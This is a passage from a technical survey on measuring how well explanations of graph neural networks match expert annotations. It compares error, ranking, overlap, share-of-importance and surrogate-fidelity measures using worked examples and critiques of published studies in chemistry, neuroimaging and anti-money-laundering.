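Many explanation methods return negative scores for parts that push the prediction down. Suppose an expert marks an atom with a 1 because it matters, and the method gives it −0.8 because it lowers the predicted probability of mutagenicity. The method and the expert agree that the atom is important, but the squared difference is 3.24. Taking the absolute value of the score first reduces this to 0.04. Setting negative scores to zero with a rectified linear unit (ReLU) gives a squared difference of 1.

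Whether to use signed scores or their absolute values depends on what the expert was asked to mark. A strong negative score is a disagreement if the expert was asked to mark evidence for the predicted class, but only the size of the score should count if the expert was asked to mark everything relevant. A 0/1 annotation does not record which instruction the expert followed, so a study has to report it.

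### Adding atom scores into fragments

Chemists tend to think in functional groups, so researchers often combine atom scores into a score for each fragment before comparing them with chemical knowledge. They must decide whether to keep the scores' signs and whether to divide by the number of atoms. Suppose a method gives the nitrogen in the example molecule a score of 0.9, each oxygen −0.4 and each of the 14 ring carbons 0.1. The annotation is 1 for the nitro group and 0 for the rings.

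| How the atom scores combine | Nitro group | Rings | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with signs | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| Sum of magnitudes | 1.70 | 1.40 | 1.23 |
| Sum with signs, divided by number of atoms | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Sum of magnitudes, divided by number of atoms | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The error varies by a factor of 14 even though the atom scores stay the same. When the scores keep their signs, those of the nitrogen and the oxygens nearly cancel, and the rings appear more important. Without the division, the rings' many small scores add up to a large one. Sums can also exceed 1 when every atom score is below 1, so MSE can be larger than MAE.

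Lopes Almeida and Pöhner (2026), in *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction*, measured the effect in real molecules. They cut the molecules into fragments using BRICS, a standard set of rules for splitting molecules at bonds that chemists know how to make or break. In a dataset of potential inhibitors of the enzyme BACE, 52% of 956 fragments had both positive and negative atom scores. To measure how much these scores cancelled, they divided the absolute value of each fragment's total score by the sum of its atoms' absolute scores. The ratio is 1 if all the scores have the same sign and near 0 if they cancel. It averaged 0.73, but only 0.43 for fragments of six atoms.

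The explanations' hit rate is the share of molecules whose top-scoring fragment belongs to a class that published research links to binding. About 19% of all fragments belong to such a class, which is roughly the hit rate expected by chance. For the same network, the hit rate was 0.399 with signed sums and 0.426 with sums of magnitudes. Over all four combinations, it ranged from barely above chance (0.223) to more than twice chance (0.426).

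Their alternative is to train the network on graphs whose nodes are fragments, so that each fragment gets one score and there are no atom scores to combine. This version had a hit rate of 0.277 on BACE, which is within the range for the combined atom scores, and Lopes Almeida and Pöhner do not claim that it finds the important groups better. Its advantage is that it leaves fewer choices open, but it still depends on where the BRICS rules cut the molecule. The group that a chemist would probably name first for BACE inhibitors occurs in 52% of the test molecules, and BRICS splits it every time.

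### People who supplied magnitudes

Much of the difficulty with scale comes from annotations that record only whether a part matters. In an earlier study, *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) asked people for amounts instead. They wanted to know whether the scores from TreeExplainer, their method for models built from decision trees, matched the way people divide credit. TreeExplainer computes Shapley values, an idea from game theory. It adds the features to the model one at a time, records how much each addition changes the output, and averages those changes over every possible order.

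The researchers recruited 33 English speakers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants saw a "sickness score" that depended on fever and cough but never on the third symptom, headache. Four versions of the score combined the symptoms in different ways, and each participant explained three cases per version by dividing the score among the three symptoms. This produced 12 consensus answers. For each one, Lundberg and colleagues added up the absolute differences between the consensus amounts and a method's amounts, which gives three times the MAE.

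In one version, fever and cough each add 2 points, and having both adds another 6. Someone with fever, cough and headache scores 10. Fever and cough each contribute 2 if considered first and 8 if considered second, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 5. An older method, named Saabas after its inventor, uses only the order in which the tree checks the features. If the tree checks fever first, the method gives fever 2 and cough 8. Against a consensus of 5 for fever, 5 for cough and 0 for headache, the summed absolute difference is 6 for Saabas and 0 for Shapley values. Comparing rankings against a 0/1 annotation would not distinguish the two methods, since both rank fever and cough above headache.

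Every method based on Shapley values matched the consensus in all 12 cases, while the Saabas method differed markedly from it in several cases where the symptoms interacted. The participants could fully understand the model they were describing, so their answers are evidence about the model itself. This avoids Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that people cannot judge faithfulness to a model they don't understand. But it works only because each model was a tree with two levels and two relevant features. Nobody can work out each input's contribution by inspecting a graph neural network, and a chemist asked to divide a prediction among 17 atoms would rely on knowledge of chemistry rather than of the model.

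### Training a network to reduce the error

MSE and MAE can also serve as training losses. Training changes a network's parameters in small steps to reduce a loss, and both errors respond to small changes in the scores, whereas a ranking changes only when two nodes swap places. On a marked node, the gradient of the squared error is nine times as large when the score is 0.1 as when it is 0.9, while the gradient of the absolute error is the same size in both cases.

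*GNES* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2021) trains graph neural networks with a loss that has three parts: the usual prediction loss, the error between the network's explanations and human annotations, and penalties that encourage tidy explanations. The method assumes that annotations are scarce, and only 10% of the graphs in its experiments had them.

The explanations have to come straight from the network's own calculations, so that the training procedure can trace how each parameter affects them. Gradients meet this condition. GNNExplainer does not, because it runs a separate search for every graph. *MEGAN* gives the general formula for a node's score in GNES as

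‖ReLU(g(∂y/∂F) · h(F))‖,

where F is the node's list of activations in some layer, y is the network's output for the class, and g and h are functions that vary with the explanation method. In the simplest case the formula takes the gradient, sets its negative entries to zero and measures the length of what remains. A node with a gradient of (0.6, −0.8) gets a score of 0.6.

A node whose gradient entries are all negative gets a score of zero, just like a node with no influence. If the annotation marks that node, the error is large, but training on the error cannot correct the score because a small change in the parameters leaves it at zero. *MEGAN* compares its model with two versions of GNES, one that follows the original and a "fixed" one that uses absolute values instead of the ReLU. With absolute values, the node with the gradient (0.6, −0.8) scores 1.0. The comparison required a new implementation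 of GNES because the published code handled only two-class problems and one graph at a time.

### The extension to whole classes

Etemadyrad and colleagues extended GNES from explanations of single graphs to explanations of whole classes. For each class, their loss is

prediction loss + αₙ · (node error) + αₑ · (edge error) + β · (inconsistency) + γ · (total size).

The node and edge errors compare the class explanation with the class annotation and can be squared or absolute. The four Greek letters set the weight of each part. For each pair of connected nodes, the inconsistency term squares the difference between their scores and multiplies the result by the importance of the edge between them. Two nodes with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and an edge of importance 0.5 give 0.32, while scores of 0.9 and 0.8 would give 0.005. The term therefore encourages nodes joined by an important edge to have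 similar scores.

The size term divides the sum of the absolute node scores by N and the sum of the absolute edge scores by N². For the nodes, this equals the MAE against an annotation of all zeros. This term therefore pushes every score towards zero during training, whatever the experts marked. When the annotation is sparse, that alone can lower the reported error.

Etemadyrad and colleagues used the data and annotations described in the previous section. The network predicted sex from structural brain connections, and age and autism from functional ones. The main network was a three-layer graph convolutional network (GCN), and a second design, DGCNN, provided a comparison. They computed local explanations with plain gradients; with guided backpropagation, which blocks negative signals on their way back through the network; and with Grad-CAM, which combines a node's activations with averaged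 gradients.

The logic-based method for building a class explanation, called concept-based, first trains the network only on prediction. It then passes the network's local explanations to the logic-based explainer of Azzolin and colleagues, which extracts a formula. Next, it retrains the network with the full loss, keeping the formula but relearning the concepts from scratch, and repeats this until the concepts stabilize.

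Etemadyrad and colleagues ran every setting five times. These are their results for the GCN with Grad-CAM, without explanation supervision and with concept-based explanation supervision.

| Task | Explanation supervision | Accuracy | Node MSE | Node MAE | Edge MSE | Edge MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, structural | None | 0.829 | 0.238 | 0.436 | – | – |
| Sex, structural | Concept-based | 0.838 | 0.111 | 0.225 | – | – |
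| Age, functional | None | 0.736 | 0.392 | 0.436 | – | – |
| Age, functional | Concept-based | 0.749 | 0.311 | 0.362 | – | – |
| Autism | None | 0.730 | 0.237 | 0.437 | 0.065 | 0.033 |
| Autism | Concept-based | 0.741 | 0.195 | 0.337 | 0.045 | 0.025 |

All the errors fell and accuracy rose slightly. With plain gradients, the concept-based version reduced node MSE by 19% to 58%. Etemadyrad and colleagues report an improvement of more than 33% on edges for both measures, but by their figures MSE fell by 34% (0.065 to 0.043) and MAE by 27% (0.033 to 0.024).

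The choice of measure also affects which way of combining individuals scores best. On the autism edges with plain gradients, taking the minimum gave the lowest MAE of the four versions (0.021) but the highest MSE (0.061). Averaging gave the highest MAE (0.031) but the second-lowest MSE (0.051).

### Checking the reported errors

The people in the test set were new to the network, but the annotations were the ones it had trained on. A lower error therefore shows that the effect of the training carries over to new brains, but not that the network can find important regions it wasn't given.

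The baseline errors are also uncertain. For the GCN on structural data, the node errors without supervision are 0.238 and 0.436 for all three explanation methods. The errors also repeat across methods on the other two tasks and with DGCNN. Identical accuracy is expected because the unsupervised network is the same each time, but plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM are different calculations and should not agree to three decimals. The unsupervised edge errors on the autism data (0.065 and 0.033) are the same even between the GCN and DGCNN. The researchers may have calculated the baseline once and copied it into the other rows. In that case, part of the fall from 0.238 to 0.111 could come from switching to Grad-CAM.

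Another part could come from how the individual scores were combined. The study does not report how it formed the class explanation in the unsupervised rows. In the previous section's example of three people, changing the combination rule from the minimum to the average lowers the squared error for the marked region from 0.81 to 0.36, and using the maximum lowers it to 0.01, all without any training. A fair comparison would use the same rule before and after supervision.

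In every row for the autism data, edge MSE is also larger than edge MAE, which is impossible if all differences lie between 0 and 1. For an MSE of 0.065 and an MAE of 0.033, some difference must have been close to 2 or larger. For the version with the minimum (0.061 and 0.021), it must have been at least 2.8. The gradient formulas in the study set no upper limit on a score, so a few very large scores could be responsible. Swapped column headings would also explain the pattern. If the scores are unlimited, training may have reduced the error partly by shrinking them.

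A comparison with trivial explanations is more damaging, because the supervised network's edge MSE of 0.045 on the autism data is more than 50 times the estimated error of an all-zero explanation. Etemadyrad and colleagues don't report this baseline, so the estimate uses the 110-region Harvard-Oxford atlas that Kunda and colleagues tried, which has 5,995 possible connections. Each class has five marked edges. If these count as 1 and all others as 0, an all-zero explanation has an MSE and an MAE of 5/5,995, or about 0.0008.

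This estimate depends on the number of regions and the coding of the annotation, which the 2024 study doesn't state. The number of regions hardly matters, since 111 regions would also give 0.0008. All zeros would give an error as high as 0.045 only if the average ran over just 111 or so connections, or if each marked edge were coded as about 7 instead of 1. The first seems unlikely because the functional graphs have a correlation for every pair of regions, and the second seems unlikely too.

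The node errors on the autism data have the same problem. Five edges touch at most ten regions. If those are the marked regions, scoring every region zero would give an error of at most 10/110, or 0.091, compared with 0.195 and 0.337 for the supervised network. On the functional data, a constant score of 0.5 has an MSE of at most 0.25 against any annotation between 0 and 1, while the study's lowest node MSE for that task, across both networks and all explanation methods, is 0.301. The constant score does worse on MAE, with an error of 0.5 against a 0/1 annotation, compared with 0.362 in the table.

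The structural result is the strongest of the three, but whether it beats a trivial explanation that scores every region zero depends on how many of the 68 regions the annotation marks per class. The supervised network has an MAE of 0.225 and an MSE of 0.111. With seven or fewer marked regions, the all-zero explanation would have lower error on both measures. With eight to 15, it would have a lower MAE but a higher MSE. With 16 or more, the network would have lower error on both. The study lists the marked regions in its supplementary material, so readers can make this comparison.

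The gains in accuracy are separate evidence because they don't depend on the annotation, but they are small. On the autism data, a gain of 1.1 percentage points would mean about 12 more people classified correctly, even if the test had included all 1,112. The tables don't show how much the five runs varied, so it is hard to tell such a gain from chance.

Two further experiments would help separate these effects. Training a network with the size and consistency penalties but no annotation would show how much of the improvement comes from smaller and smoother scores. Training another to match an equally long list of randomly chosen regions would show whether the experts' list is easier to match than an arbitrary one, and whether it improves accuracy more.

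## Ranking, overlap and share-of-importance measures

Squared and absolute error depend on the exact size of every importance score, but for many explanation methods, only the order of the scores or the few highest-scoring parts are very meaningful. Other measures therefore compare the gold standard with the order of the scores, the highest-scoring parts, or each part's share of the total importance. Each measure avoids some problems of scale by ignoring information, and the information it ignores can affect which explanation scores best.

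### Measures of order

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen marked part scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, with a tie counted as half. In the six-node example, the two marked and four unmarked nodes form eight pairs. Explanation A ranks all eight correctly, so its AUROC is 1.0. Explanation C ranks seven correctly but scores marked node 2 (0.1) below unmarked node 3 (0.2), so its AUROC is 0.875. Explanation B scores every node zero, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5, the average for random scores.

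AUROC needs no threshold, and it stays the same if every score doubles or rises by 0.3. It also gives mistakes at the top and bottom of the list equal weight, which matters when the annotation is sparse. Suppose an annotation marks five of 5,995 brain connections and an explanation ranks 20 unmarked connections above all five. The AUROC is 0.997, although a neuroscientist reading down the list would see 20 wrong connections before the first right one.

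Average precision is stricter about the top of the list. At each marked part, it takes the share of parts ranked so far that are marked, then averages these shares. For C, the share is 1 at node 1 and 2/3 at node 2, so the average precision is 0.83. For the 20 misplaced brain connections, it is only 0.13. The drawback is that the chance level depends on the annotation, because random scores get an average precision roughly equal to the share of all parts that are marked. A value of 0.33 is no better than chance on the six-node graph but would be very good for the brain connections.

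The same gap appears when researchers grade models instead of explanations. Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, trained three GNNs to find the 0.1% of transfers in a synthetic bank dataset that were illicit. The models' AUROCs were all between 97.4% and 98.2%, but their areas under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, ranged from 25.7% to 64.9%.

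Spearman's rank correlation is the correlation between the ranks of the scores and the ranks of the annotation values. It suits graded gold standards, such as the Crippen contributions to logP. With a 0/1 annotation, explanation A gets 0.98 instead of 1 because it ranks node 1 above node 2, while the annotation ties them. C gets 0.66, and B has no rank correlation because its scores don't vary.

### Measures of overlap

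Overlap measures turn the scores into a set, usually the k highest-scoring parts, and compare it with the set of marked parts. The simplest is the top-k hit rate, the share of inputs for which at least one of the top k parts is marked. A and C both score a top-1 hit on the six-node graph because both rank node 1 highest. The hit rate doesn't measure how many marked parts the explanation misses.

Jaccard overlap, also called intersection over union, divides the number of parts in both sets by the number in either. A's top two nodes are the marked ones, so its Jaccard overlap is 1. C's top two are nodes 1 and 3, which share one node with the annotation out of three, so its overlap is 1/3. The result depends on k. With k = 3, both explanations get 2/3, because A's top three include an unmarked node and C's now include node 2.

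F1 combines precision, the share of selected parts that are marked, with recall, the share of marked parts that the explanation selects:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For a single input, F1 equals 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard overlap. The two measures therefore rank explanations of the same input in the same order, but F1 is higher when the overlap is partial. C has an F1 of 0.5.

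In text, the parts are tokens and the score is token F1. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) established the standard text versions in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the correct answer. Besides token F1, it has a version that works on whole phrases and counts a phrase as found if its Jaccard overlap with a marked phrase reaches about one half. Suppose a reader marks "not very good" in a film review and the explanation selects "was not very good". The overlap is 3/4, so the phrase counts as fully found, while token F1 is 0.86. For explanations that give every token a score, ERASER uses the area under the precision-recall curve. (It also has two measures based on deleting words, which test faithfulness.)

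Later projects mostly extended these scores rather than replacing them. Mathew, Saha and colleagues applied them to hate speech in *HateXplain* (2021). In 2022, Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues presented *ferret*, a software library that computes them for transformer language models.

### Share of importance and distance

The share of importance is the sum of the absolute scores on the marked parts divided by the sum over all parts. It is 1.1/2.7, or 0.41, for A and 1.0/1.2, or 0.83, for C. It is undefined for B because B's total is zero. A uniform explanation would get 0.33 on this graph, so A is barely better than that, even though its ranking is perfect.

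This measure needs no threshold, and doubling the scores doesn't affect it, but adding or subtracting a constant does. For example, min-max normalisation would raise A's share from 0.41 to 1. The share also doesn't penalise missing parts, so an explanation that put all its importance on node 1 would get a perfect share even though it gave node 2 none.

Unlike these measures, earth mover's distance accounts for how far a wrongly highlighted part is from the right place. It rescales the scores and the annotation so that each adds up to 1, treats them as two piles of earth, and finds the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. This requires a distance between parts, such as the number of bonds between two atoms or of pixels between two points.

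Suppose the six nodes form a chain with neighbours one step apart. After rescaling, C has a weight of 0.75 on node 1, 0.08 on node 2 and 0.17 on node 3, while the annotation has 0.5 on each of the first two nodes. Moving 0.25 from node 1 to node 2 and 0.17 from node 3 to node 2 makes C match the annotation, so its earth mover's distance is 0.42. The distance for A is 1.76, because more than half its weight is on nodes 3 to 6. The distance would be 1.5 for an explanation with all its weight on node 3 and 4.5 for one with all its weight on node 6, although both have a share of 0 and an AUROC of 0.375.

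| Measure | A | B | C | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.875 | Scale, how sparse the annotation is, distance |
| Average precision | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.83 | Scale, distance |
| Rank correlation | 0.98 | – | 0.66 | Scale, distance |
| Top-1 hit | Yes | – | Yes | Scale, everything below the top, distance |
| Top-2 Jaccard | 1.0 | – | 0.33 | Scale, order within the top two, distance |
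| Top-2 F1 | 1.0 | – | 0.50 | Scale, order within the top two, distance |
| Share of importance | 0.41 | – | 0.83 | Missed parts, distance |
| Earth mover's distance (lower is better) | 1.76 | – | 0.42 | Overall size of the scores |

MSE ranks the explanations C, A, B from best to worst, while MAE ranks them C, B, A. AUROC and average precision both give A, C, B. Top-2 Jaccard also ranks A above C, but placing B requires an arbitrary way to break ties. The share of importance and earth mover's distance rank C above A, as MSE and MAE do. A is the better explanation for someone who will read only the top two nodes, and C is better for someone who will look at a heat map of the whole graph.

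### Molecules with nothing to highlight

AUROC is undefined when the annotation marks nothing, as for a molecule without a benzene ring, or marks everything. Such annotations are common in chemistry. For *B-XAIC Dataset*, Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) took 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, and defined seven tasks whose answers follow from the molecule's structure. The tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus, halogens, indole (a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring), structures known to cause false alarms in laboratory screening, more than four rings, and rings of more than six atoms. In the boron task, 97.8% of the molecules have no part that matters more than the rest, so AUROC alone could grade explanations for only the other 2.2%.

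For these molecules the right explanation is uniform, so Proszewska and colleagues check the scores for outliers. A score is an outlier if it lies outside the range of the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times the width of that range. If the middle half runs from 0.2 to 0.4, for example, any score below −0.1 or above 0.7 is an outlier. An explanation gets 1 if it has no outliers and 0 otherwise. A fixed threshold would not work, because one method may give every atom a score near zero and another a score of about 4.5, and both explanations are uniform.

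They used AUROC for the molecules that do have a marked part and then averaged the two results. These are some of the node scores for a graph isomorphism network (GIN), the GNN that predicted best.

| Explanation method | No outliers | AUROC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Deconvolution | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
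| GNNExplainer | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Methods that found the marked atoms well also tended to highlight atoms in molecules that had none marked. Guided backpropagation had the best AUROC but produced outliers in more than half of the molecules that should have had none.

A trivial explanation that gives every atom the same score does better than all of them. It has no outliers (1.0) and every pair is a tie (0.5), for an average of 0.75. The best average for any combination of network and explanation method in the benchmark was 0.69 for nodes and 0.68 for edges. Random scores between 0 and 1 would also get close to 0.75, since they almost never produce outliers by this rule. An explanation that gives half the atoms a 1 and the other half a 0 has no outliers by this rule either, though it is far from uniform. The two columns are therefore more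 informative than their average.

Proszewska and colleagues chose GIN because its near-perfect predictions suggest that it relies on the right chemistry, though they acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed. Its prediction F1 was at least 98% on five tasks but about 93% on the other two, screening structures and large rings. Only 5.5% of the molecules have a large ring. If that F1 is an average weighted by class size, a classifier that always predicted "no" would score about 92%, so GIN may hardly have learned to detect large rings. A low AUROC for its explanations on that task would then be due to GIN rather than the explanation method.

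### Winners that depend on the planted signal

Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, used both hit rates and shares of importance. They wanted to find genes involved in breast cancer, but began with small synthetic graphs planted with four kinds of signal. The "needle" is a single node in a graph of eight. The "hub" is a central node and its neighbours in a graph of ten. The "pathway" is five connected nodes, in a graph of twelve, that rise or fall together. The "cascade" is a chain of five nodes whose signal grows from one end to the other. The networks classified every test graph correctly.

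They compared Saliency, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and GNNExplainer on 20 held-out graphs per signal. Saliency takes the gradient at the actual input, while Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual one. LRP passes the output back through the network and divides it among the nodes at each layer. Each cell gives the top-1 hit rate, followed by the share of absolute importance on the planted nodes.

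| Signal | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | GNNExplainer | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | 1.00 / 0.27 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.17 | 0.70 / 0.65 |
| Hub | 1.00 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 0.68 | 1.00 / 0.92 |
| Pathway | 0.70 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 0.73 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.72 |
| Cascade | 0.90 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.78 | 0.95 / 0.48 | 1.00 / 0.77 |

Higgins and colleagues conclude that Saliency is best for single nodes and that Integrated Gradients and LRP are better for signals spread over several nodes. The shares of importance support the second conclusion. The first depends on which measure is used, because Saliency always ranked the needle first but gave it only 27% of the importance, less than half of what Integrated Gradients gave it.

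The shares need a baseline too. A uniform explanation would put 5/12 of its importance, or 0.42, on the pathway, so Saliency's 0.46 and GNNExplainer's 0.50 are only slightly above that baseline. On the needle, GNNExplainer's share is 0.17, compared with 0.125 for a uniform explanation.

Their third measure, the top-5 hit rate, is almost uninformative on graphs this small. Five nodes picked at random from twelve include at least one of the five pathway nodes 97% of the time, and Saliency's hit rate was 90%. The fourth measure is the share of positive importance, which leaves out negative scores. For Integrated Gradients on the pathway it was 0.90 instead of 0.73, so the treatment of signs matters here as much as it does for squared error.

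The scores also depend on the network. In a separate comparison of LRP variants, the network for the needle task was only 80% accurate, and the variant in the table put 16% of its importance on the needle instead of 65%. We can't expect an explanation method to find a signal that the network often misses.

On real data, the GNN distinguished tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. The researchers chose four well-known cancer genes and, for each, defined the region to find as the gene and the proteins that interact with it. They divided the average importance inside the region by the average outside, a measure similar to the share of importance. Integrated Gradients had the highest ratio of the four methods for every gene, between 4.4 and 11.2, but the lowest AUROC, between 0.26 and 0.29, which is well below chance. Saliency had ratios of 2.0 to 2.8 but AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.60.

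Marked genes can have a higher average score than unmarked genes even when the AUROC is low. Suppose three marked genes have scores of 10, 0 and 0, and three unmarked genes each have a score of 1. The marked genes' average is 3.3 times the unmarked genes' average, but the AUROC is 0.33 because two of the three marked genes score below every unmarked gene. Integrated Gradients apparently gave a few genes in each region very high scores and most of the others very low ones. Of its 50 top-scoring genes, 19 were in the region around the gene TP53, compared with about five expected by chance. This may be the better result for a laboratory that can follow up only a handful of genes.

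### Rings of illicit transfers

Shahbazi and colleagues used a money-laundering dataset of about 5 million synthetic transfers. Its creators planted laundering schemes with known shapes, such as many accounts paying into one ("fan-in") or money travelling in a circle ("cycle"). When the GNN classifies a transfer in one of these schemes, the other transfers in the scheme are the gold standard for the explanation. The researchers took the top k edges of each explanation, with k equal to the size of the scheme, and measured their Jaccard overlap with the gold standard.

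They sampled five transfers for each of seven patterns and scored every explanation method on the same 35 transfers. For the best of the three GNNs, the mean overlap was 21.4% for GNNExplainer, 10.5% for the network's own attention weights and 1.0% for randomly chosen edges. GNNExplainer beat the random choice on all 35 transfers. Overlap differed greatly between patterns. GNNExplainer reached 34.8% on fan-in, but on "gather-scatter", where money collects in one account and then spreads out again, it reached 8.1% and the attention weights reached 12.6%. The attention weights also scored higher than GNNExplainer on this pattern for the other two GNNs.

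A GNN with three layers can only use transfers up to three steps away, so part of a ring may be out of reach. Shahbazi and colleagues counted only the reachable transfers as the gold standard and reported separately how much of each ring they covered. This is fair to the explanation method, which cannot highlight what the network never received, but it makes the scores look better than they would if measured against the entire ring, which an investigator may need. Shahbazi and colleagues left out an eighth pattern, "bipartite", because none of its transfers was reachable. In the "stack" pattern, where only 24% of the ring was reachable on average, the overlap was about 4%.

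Some of the figures don't fit the description. If k equals the number of edges in the gold standard, precision and recall must be equal, but they differ even for fully reachable patterns (49.1% and 50.8% for fan-in). For the stack pattern, the mean overlap (4.09%) is higher than the mean precision (3.71%), which is impossible because the union of two sets is at least as large as either one. These discrepancies are too small to cast doubt on the gap between 21.4% and 1.0%.

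Shahbazi and colleagues call this overlap "faithfulness" and conclude that the GNN relies on laundering patterns rather than spurious correlations. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, however, it measures agreement with a gold standard. An overlap of 8% on gather-scatter could mean that GNNExplainer missed the edges the network used, or that the network used edges outside the ring, and the score can't distinguish the two. Proszewska and colleagues also describe their benchmark as a test of faithfulness. They have somewhat more reason to, since their labels follow from the marked atoms and GIN predicts those labels almost perfectly on five of the seven tasks.

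### Three measures on images

Earth mover's distance is easy to apply to images because their parts have a natural distance between them. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) used it to study suppressor variables, features that contain no information about the answer but help a model cancel noise. Suppose one sensor records signal plus noise and a second records only the noise. The best model subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1, and an explanation based on them gives each sensor half the importance. The gold standard marks only the first sensor, so the share of importance on marked features is 0.5.

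PatternLocal starts from a local linear model such as LIME's. It then replaces each feature's weight with a measure of how closely that feature varies with the linear model's output in similar examples. The second sensor's noise does not vary with the recovered signal, so the sensor's importance falls to zero. This result is debatable, because the model being explained does use the second sensor.

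Gjølbye and colleagues tested the method on brain scans, each with three to five artificial lesions added by the dataset's creators. They measured earth mover's distance, divided by the largest possible distance in the image, and importance mass error, which is 1 minus the share of importance. They chose the second measure because a model may need only some of the lesion pixels, and it doesn't penalise an explanation for leaving out the rest. Lower is better for both measures, which they calculated for the full explanations and again for only the parts with scores above 0.9.

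| Method | Distance, all parts | Mass error, all parts | Distance, above 0.9 | Mass error, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Saliency | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Sobel edge filter | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |

Over all parts, the two measures nearly agree. Integrated Gradients ranks first of nine methods on both, and PatternLocal ranks eighth. Above 0.9, PatternLocal has the lowest distance but only the sixth-lowest mass error. It highlighted two or three patches per scan, which were close to the lesions but much larger, so most of the importance fell just outside the lesions.

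For Integrated Gradients, the threshold moved the two measures in opposite directions. Mass error fell from 0.894 to 0.538, while earth mover's distance rose from 0.101 to 0.166. This is probably because the method's few strongest pixels often landed on one lesion, which lowers the mass error but raises the earth mover's distance, since importance must then be moved to the other lesions.

Gjølbye and colleagues also report MSE on smaller synthetic images, but not on the brain scans. In one experiment, each image contained two shapes, and the class depended on whether both were brighter or darker than the background, or one was brighter and the other darker. As the researchers gradually replaced independent noise with noise correlated between neighbouring pixels, which creates suppressors, every method except PatternLocal got worse by all three measures. On the brain scans, however, which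 method is best can depend on whether distance or mass error is used.

The choice of measure also affected the comparison at the tuning stage, because the researchers tuned each method's settings to minimise earth mover's distance to the gold standard on separate validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one and Saliency had none. This tuning requires a gold standard, which isn't available outside a benchmark.

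The comparison included two edge filters, Sobel and Laplace, as trivial explanations that highlight sharp boundaries. When the shapes could appear anywhere in the image and the noise was correlated, these filters matched or beat PatternLocal, which was well ahead of the other explanation methods.

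## Fidelity of a surrogate explainer to its model

Surrogate fidelity measures how closely a surrogate explainer's outputs match its model's. Unlike error, ranking and overlap scores, it needs no gold standard. A surrogate must score well on fidelity before anyone can take it as a description of the model. If a rule disagrees with a GNN on a third of all molecules, for example, the GNN can't be using that rule to classify them.

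### Matching classes and matching numbers

For a classifier, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the model give the same class, whether or not that class is correct. Suppose a GNN classifies ten molecules and gets eight right. A surrogate that gives the GNN's answer every time, including the two mistakes, has a fidelity of 1.0 and an accuracy of 0.8. If it gave the true label every time instead, its accuracy would be 1.0 and its fidelity 0.8.

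When the model predicts a number, exact matches are rare, so researchers measure the distance between the two outputs. They can use MAE or R². If f(x) is the model's output, g(x) the surrogate's and f̄ the model's average output, then

R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f̄)².

Suppose a model predicts delays of 10, 20 and 30 minutes for three flights, and the surrogate predicts 12, 20 and 28. The MAE is 1.33 minutes and R² is 0.96. A surrogate that always predicted 20, the mean of the model's predictions, would have an MAE of 6.67 minutes and an R² of 0. Unlike MAE and the share of matching classes, R² compares the surrogate with this constant prediction.

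The measure comes from work on extracting rules from neural networks. In 1996 Craven and Shavlik published Trepan, an algorithm that builds a decision tree from a trained network's predictions, and reported the share of test examples for which the tree and the network gave the same classification. LIME, published in 2016, applied the idea to single predictions. It fits a simple model to the original model's predictions on altered copies of one input, giving more weight to the copies closest to that input.

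A local surrogate can fit the model well near the input it explains and badly elsewhere. If the model computes x² and the surrogate is its tangent line at x = 1, the model outputs 1.21 at x = 1.1 and the surrogate outputs 1.20, but at x = 3 they output 9 and 5. A local fidelity score means little unless the study also reports how far from the input it tested the surrogate.

In *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush*, Ahmed, Barua and colleagues (2022) measured local fidelity for a model that predicts take-off delays. For each of 158,147 flights, they added up the contributions an explanation assigned to the flight's features and compared the total with the model's prediction. LIME was off by 8.62 minutes on average, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, by a few millionths of a minute.

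SHAP's result is near-perfect because its contributions must, by design, add up to the prediction. Assigning the whole prediction to one arbitrary feature would also give an error of zero. Ahmed and colleagues also compared each method's feature ranking with that of another model, which predicts delays from the most similar past flights. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, SHAP scored 0.81 and LIME 0.82. This comparison doesn't test faithfulness either, because the benchmark is a different model, but it shows that a large difference in local fidelity need not appear in the order of the features.

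### How GLGExplainer builds its formula

GLGExplainer is the logic-based surrogate of Azzolin and colleagues. It turns local explanations into a formula in six steps.

1. PGExplainer, a local explanation method, gives each edge of each graph an importance score.
2. A threshold removes the low-scoring edges. The remaining edges often form several separate pieces, and each piece counts as one local explanation.
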